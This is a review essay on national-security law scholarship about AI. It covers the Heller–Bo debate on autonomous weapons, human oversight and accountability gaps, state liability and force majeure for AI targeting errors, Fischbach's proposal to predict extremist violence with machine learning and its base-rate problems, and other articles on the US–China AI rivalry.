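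Heller concluded that people should stay in the loop when the machine is unreliable and leave it when the machine is reliable. But someone has to know beforehand whether the machine is reliable, and they cannot learn that from a 20-second check. His 2023 article also supports Bo here, because it cites research in which neither expertise nor warnings stopped people from trusting automation too much. Both think rushed human approval is a poor safeguard. Heller would remove it once the weapon has proved reliable, whereas Bo wants to know how it changes decisions and who is accountable for the result.

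### The missing human error rate

Bo also questioned how anyone could show that machines make fewer targeting errors than people when there are no statistics on human errors. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines, and a rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next battle.

Heller cited the psychological studies and records of how well soldiers shoot, but these measure tasks only loosely similar to a military attack. He also cited an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. This shows that the problem is important, but not how often soldiers make the mistake. The figure could be 70 per cent whether one attack in ten killed civilians or one in a thousand.

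Bo is right that there is no benchmark for how well soldiers perform, and this weakens Heller's position more than hers. He requires a state to prove that its weapon performs at least as well as soldiers, which no state can do without that benchmark.

Bo also made the more basic objection that distinction and proportionality require judgement in context, which an algorithm's output cannot replace. Heller answered that she never explained why recognising a surrender, or telling a pickup truck from a tank, takes more than object recognition. He has a point about the truck. But Bo had also reported that many states still find it difficult to train a system to recognise surrender, so calling that task object recognition does not show that a machine can do it.

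### Who can be punished

Heller agreed with his critics that nobody can punish a machine and that some killings by autonomous weapons will leave an accountability gap. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known risk.

Heller thought the large number of people who build and operate an autonomous weapon might help prosecutors, though critics worry that it lets each person blame another. In his view, only one of them needs to have known that the weapon could cause the harm. Suppose a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. If the programmer who tested it knew this could happen, a court could convict the programmer even though the officer who launched it did not know. The court might also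 convict a commander without knowing which subordinate was guilty, because the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need only show that the culprit belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody is guilty when a weapon makes an error that nobody foresaw. Heller answered that the same is true of soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if he was grossly careless. On this argument, an accountability gap is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than soldiers do.

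Bo accepted that the gap already exists but did not accept that it is inevitable. She drew on *'Mistakes' in War*, a 2024 article by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, which describes how responsibility gets lost in an ordinary targeting process. An analyst feels pressure to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander relies on it, and afterwards everyone blames the intelligence. Bo expected AI to add more steps where responsibility can be lost. She also feared that courts would blame whoever was closest to the machine. In some aviation accidents, pilots took the blame even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

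Bo therefore wanted lawyers to reconsider the basic elements of a war crime for joint errors. When a system fails and hits the wrong people, it is unclear whose act the attack is. Since people will mostly supervise, their crime will more often be failing to stop an attack, and courts will have to ask which risks they could foresee. Causation will also be harder to prove, because years may separate a programmer's work from a death and it may be impossible to trace how the software reached its output. Bo did not propose a finished set of rules for these problems. When she wrote, no court had tried a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Heller did not respond to this part of her reply in his rejoinder.

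### Two ways to measure the accountability gap

An example with invented figures shows why the two sides can draw different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose soldiers and autonomous weapons each carry out 1,000 attacks. "Wrongful" attacks include honest mistakes that kill civilians.

| | Soldiers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a wrongful killing | 60 | 20 |
| Someone is punishable | 6 | 0 |
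| Nobody is punishable | 54 | 20 |
| Share with nobody punishable | 90% | 100% |

Heller's argument relies on the number of unpunished killings, which falls from 54 to 20. Critics who object that machines leave nobody to punish rely on the share of killings that go unpunished, which rises from 90 to 100 per cent. The number matters most to someone who wants fewer victims, but someone who thinks that every victim's family is owed a chance of justice, or that commanders take more care when they might go to prison, will also care about the share.

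A change in the law can reduce the share of wrongful killings that go unpunished, even if the weapons do not improve. If states made serious carelessness a crime, and someone was punishable for a quarter of the wrongful killings in each column, the unpunished share would fall to 75 per cent for both. That would leave 45 unpunished killings by soldiers and 15 by machines. Bo is right that the present gap is partly a legal choice, but machines would still have the lower numbers that support Heller's case.

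That advantage depends on the number of attacks staying the same. Heller thought the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons was that they would make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers and fewer foreign civilians would die. He did not think this justified a ban, since most modern weapons have had a similar effect. But with the original figures, 2,700 attacks by machines would result in as many unpunished killings as 1,000 attacks by soldiers, and 3,000 would result in as many wrongful killings in total.

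## Essays on state liability for AI errors and on AI in counterterrorism

A state whose forces launch a weapon that wrongfully kills someone may owe reparation, such as compensation, even when nobody can be convicted, because state responsibility is separate from the criminal responsibility of soldiers and programmers. Albader (2023), who teaches at Kuwait International Law School, asked whether a state could avoid this responsibility by pleading force majeure, an excuse for breaches caused by an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond the state's control. She concluded that the plea should never succeed after an AI error in armed conflict.

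### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the leading statement of the rules in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Attributing the use of a weapon to a state is rarely difficult. A state's armed forces are part of the state, so what they launch is the state's act, even if software chose the target. The same applies to a group that acts on the state's instructions or under its control. But the state's own records may not show what the software did, and without such records it is hard to establish what went wrong. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the US Department of War was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed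 civilians in Iraq in 2024 and said it could not determine whether AI was used.

A breach of the law is harder to show. Suppose a state sends an autonomous aircraft to attack tanks, and the aircraft destroys a bus with 20 passengers instead. Albader largely assumes that such a mistake violates the law of armed conflict. But proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected, and the law requires only feasible precautions in attack. A state that tested the aircraft thoroughly and checked the area could argue that it broke no rule and therefore needs no excuse. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake protects a state, and Albader's essay does not settle the question.

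### The conditions for force majeure

A state in breach can plead force majeure only if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it "materially impossible" to comply. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

A state cannot plead force majeure when its carelessness caused the harm, even if the harm was an accident. In 1906 French officers at firing practice on a warship killed an American aboard a passing ship, and France had to pay reparation. By contrast, the Commission accepted that force majeure might cover bombs that fall accidentally from an aircraft in distress. Albader limits this to cases where the distress was unavoidable.

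Albader argued that the excuse can be available in war. Some lawyers think it never is, because the 1907 Hague Convention and Additional Protocol I make a state responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces. But she cited a tribunal that accepted the excuse when France sought the return of lighthouses that Greece had requisitioned in 1915 and enemy forces had later destroyed. She then examined each condition for the excuse.

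The plea of irresistible force is weak because nothing forced the aircraft to attack the bus, and the state could have tested it for longer or kept it on the ground. The plea is stronger if an enemy hacked the aircraft, since no system is completely secure. Albader argued that the state could have prevented that too, by not using the weapon until nobody could hack it.

The state will argue that the error was unforeseen because no test ever produced it. Albader answered that earlier accidents have put states on notice. In 2007, for example, a semi-autonomous weapon malfunctioned and killed several South African soldiers. The result depends on how broadly a court describes the event. Anyone can foresee that some autonomous weapon will misidentify something, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen that a particular weapon would mistake a particular bus for a tank. Under Albader's broad description,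 almost every weapon accident would be foreseeable.

Albader thought a malfunction could never meet the condition of being beyond the state's control, because the state chose to use the weapon. She was more willing to accept that insurgents armed with autonomous weapons might be beyond a government's control, but thought states could already foresee that danger.

Albader was more generous to the state on material impossibility. He thought a state could probably show that compliance had become impossible if it could not regain control of a hijacked weapon or stop one that had malfunctioned beyond repair. This is plausible if a court looks only at the minutes after launch, but the state could have complied by not launching the aircraft.

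After Burundi expelled Libyan nationals, a tribunal rejected its plea because Burundi's own decision had created the situation. In the bus case, poor training data or a skipped test would probably count against the state in the same way. Albader thought the cause of a malfunction might be difficult to establish.

### Whether using the weapon means accepting the risk

Albader argues mainly that any plea that survives these conditions must fail because the state assumed the risk. The Commission says a state can do this "expressly, by agreement, or by clear implication". In her view, a state that uses an autonomous weapon accepts by implication the risk that the weapon might malfunction or be hacked.

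This is convincing when the state knows that a weapon is unpredictable, for example because it changes its behaviour after launch, but much less so for a rare fault in a thoroughly tested system. Albader argued that the state assumes the risk by going ahead, even if it took every precaution. The same reasoning would apply to any weapon that can fail. It would also rule out the excuse for the aircraft in distress, since the air force had chosen to fly with bombs on board.

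Albader compared autonomous weapons with space objects, whose launching state is absolutely liable for damage they cause on the ground. But states accepted that liability in a treaty, and they have not done so for autonomous weapons. She called for a new framework making clear that states must assume all these risks, so her conclusion is partly a proposal for what the law should be.

Albader also argued that force majeure cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside, and that distinction and proportionality are such norms. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the fundamental rules of the law of armed conflict "intransgressible", but it declined to decide whether they were peremptory. If Albader is right, a state that breached distinction or proportionality could not rely on force majeure even if it met the other conditions.

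Her conclusion is probably right in most cases, because force majeure seldom succeeds even in peacetime. A state with a good testing record would do better to argue that it committed no breach.

### Fischbach's plan to predict extremist violence

*A New AI Strategy to Combat Domestic Terrorism and Violent Extremism* (Fischbach, 2020), the Online Edition's essay on AI in counterterrorism, compared two communities that were using machine learning to identify people likely to harm others. The national security community had money, talent and broad legal access to data. The social policy community, made up mostly of state and local agencies, was short of all three but was getting better results. Fischbach, a Defense Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, called this a "revealing inversion".

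His main example was child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Two social scientists studied all 76,894 reports of abuse or neglect that the county had screened over four years, using more than 100 pieces of information about each family. They found that staff had chosen to investigate 48 per cent of the lowest-risk families and dismissed reports about 27 per cent of the highest-risk ones. In August 2016 the county introduced a decision-support system that scores each family from 1 to 20. The county reported that staff then identified high-risk calls more accurately, and a later revision raised the tool's success rate at predicting bad outcomes from 78 to 90 per cent. Some of Fischbach's other examples are less solid. One is only an estimate by researchers that a bail algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to 25 per cent.

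Fischbach thought the difference lay in the data. Social agencies can follow a person through health, school and court records over many years. They also record what officials did and what happened afterwards, so an algorithm can learn which interventions worked. Intelligence agencies mostly collect snapshots of a present threat, and had no uniform way of recording whether an operation succeeded.

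He therefore wanted intelligence agencies to combine their records on known threats and to collect information specifically for algorithms, even if human analysts would have little use for it. He also suggested using American welfare and police records to learn which conditions produce threats abroad. For domestic extremism, he proposed combining social service records, intelligence and social media data to predict when extremist speech will turn into violence.

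### Privacy and the legal limits

For the project on foreign threats, Fischbach proposed removing all identifying information from the American records and barring federal staff from viewing them. An oversight panel that included civil liberties representatives would approve the software and audit its results. The panel would also help assess whether the software increased or reduced the number of people targeted.

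These safeguards suit research into general patterns better than warnings about individuals, because a warning must be linked to a name before anyone can act on it. Fischbach did not explain when the government could make that link or how a person could challenge a wrong score. He also questioned whether a machine's review of personal data intrudes on privacy as much as a human's. Perhaps it intrudes less while the result stays inside the machine, but a person reported to investigators is still affected.

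The government's idea of a threat can also change, so a database built for one purpose could easily serve another. Fischbach wanted to build on National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 from Donald Trump's first term, which ordered agencies to share identity data on five categories of threat. Trump's second administration gave the same number to a memorandum on domestic terrorism. According to Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI's 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025), that memorandum focuses particularly on tax-exempt organisations, including nonprofits.

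### The problem of rare events

An algorithm that works for child protection may fail against terrorism because attackers are so rare. In the invented figures below, the same tool screens two groups. It catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | General population | Families already reported |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 10,000,000 people | 10,000 families |
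| Real cases | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 100,000 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 0.09% | about 91% |

In the general population, only about one flagged person in 1,100 is dangerous, and the tool still misses ten attackers. If investigators spent ten hours on each flag, they would need about a million hours, a year's work for 500 people. At least half the flags would be correct only if the tool flagged no more than about nine in every million harmless people.

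Fischbach's essay does not address this problem. It gives no rate of false alarms for the Allegheny tool and does not discuss how rare attackers are. His panel might notice that too many people were being targeted, but it could not change the arithmetic behind the false alarms. His own evidence also suggests that false alarms do harm. In Broward County, Florida, researchers found that giving families unnecessarily intensive services was worse than giving them none.

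The rarity of attackers also makes such a tool hard to train. Fischbach quoted a terrorism research centre's finding that there are "no known pathways" or reliable predictors of extremist violence, and hoped that algorithms would find patterns that people had missed. There may be no stable pattern, or too few attackers to reveal one. *The (Non) Deus-Ex Machina* (2021) warned that expectations of machine learning in domestic counterterrorism had exceeded what was technically possible. A more realistic use would be to help investigators rank people they already have good reason to suspect, since real cases are more common among them.

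### What has changed since 2020

Fischbach called fragmented intelligence "an inherently poor fit for AI", which was fair for algorithms that needed similar records for thousands of people. Large language models can now turn reports and messages in many languages into consistent records, so the format of intelligence matters much less. But they cannot supply facts that nobody collected, and attackers are still rare.

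His description of a security community still struggling to see how AI could be useful is also out of date. Tech Policy Press reported that American officials have confirmed using AI to assist airstrikes in Iran. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will strengthen states' counterterrorism, often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties.

The causes of violence may be changing too. *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI is disrupting labour markets and creating conditions that have historically led to political violence. If so, an algorithm trained on data about past extremists might flag the wrong people.

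### Other articles on AI and national security

The Main Edition has published little else on AI. Judging by the titles in volumes 12 to 17 and volume 18, issue 1 (the latest as of December 2026), only two articles besides Heller's are mainly about AI, and both concern the rivalry between the United States and China. No article is mainly about AI in intelligence, surveillance or military procurement.

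Jason Jia-Xi Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, in the Harvard National Security Journal's Volume 17, Issue 1 (2025), argues that the rivalry between the United States and China is more than a contest between democracy and autocracy. In the United States, the states lead on AI regulation. China is more centralised, but its local governments also experiment with AI policy. Wu argues that technology companies in both countries exploit differences between jurisdictions and increasingly act as regulators themselves. If he is right, a government that relies on these companies for national security may find it harder to control them.

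The Harvard National Security Journal's *Main Edition* page lists Tal Feldman's *The New Foreign Agents* in volume 18. Feldman, a former AI engineer for the US government, argues that Chinese AI companies are a new generation of foreign agents because Chinese law requires their models to promote the government and its propaganda. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register and disclose it. One difficulty with this approach is deciding whether a company acts for the Chinese government merely by obeying a law that binds all its competitors.

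Other articles cover the economics of the same rivalry. In *National Security and the New Command Economy*, Eichensehr and Deeks (2026) examine how the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel and made semiconductor companies hand over a percentage of their profits from sales to China in exchange for export licences. They consider some of these measures illegal. In volume 16, Anu Bradford, Eileen Li and Matthew Waxman trace the technology strategies of the United States, China and the European Union to domestic institutions.

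Naz Khatoon Modirzadeh's article in volume 17 may matter more for autonomous weapons, though it is not about AI. She describes how some American military lawyers are preparing for a large war against an opponent such as China. They want to interpret the law of armed conflict to give commanders more discretion and let them act faster, with fewer of the extra policies that protect civilians. If their view prevails, American autonomous weapons may have to meet a lower standard.
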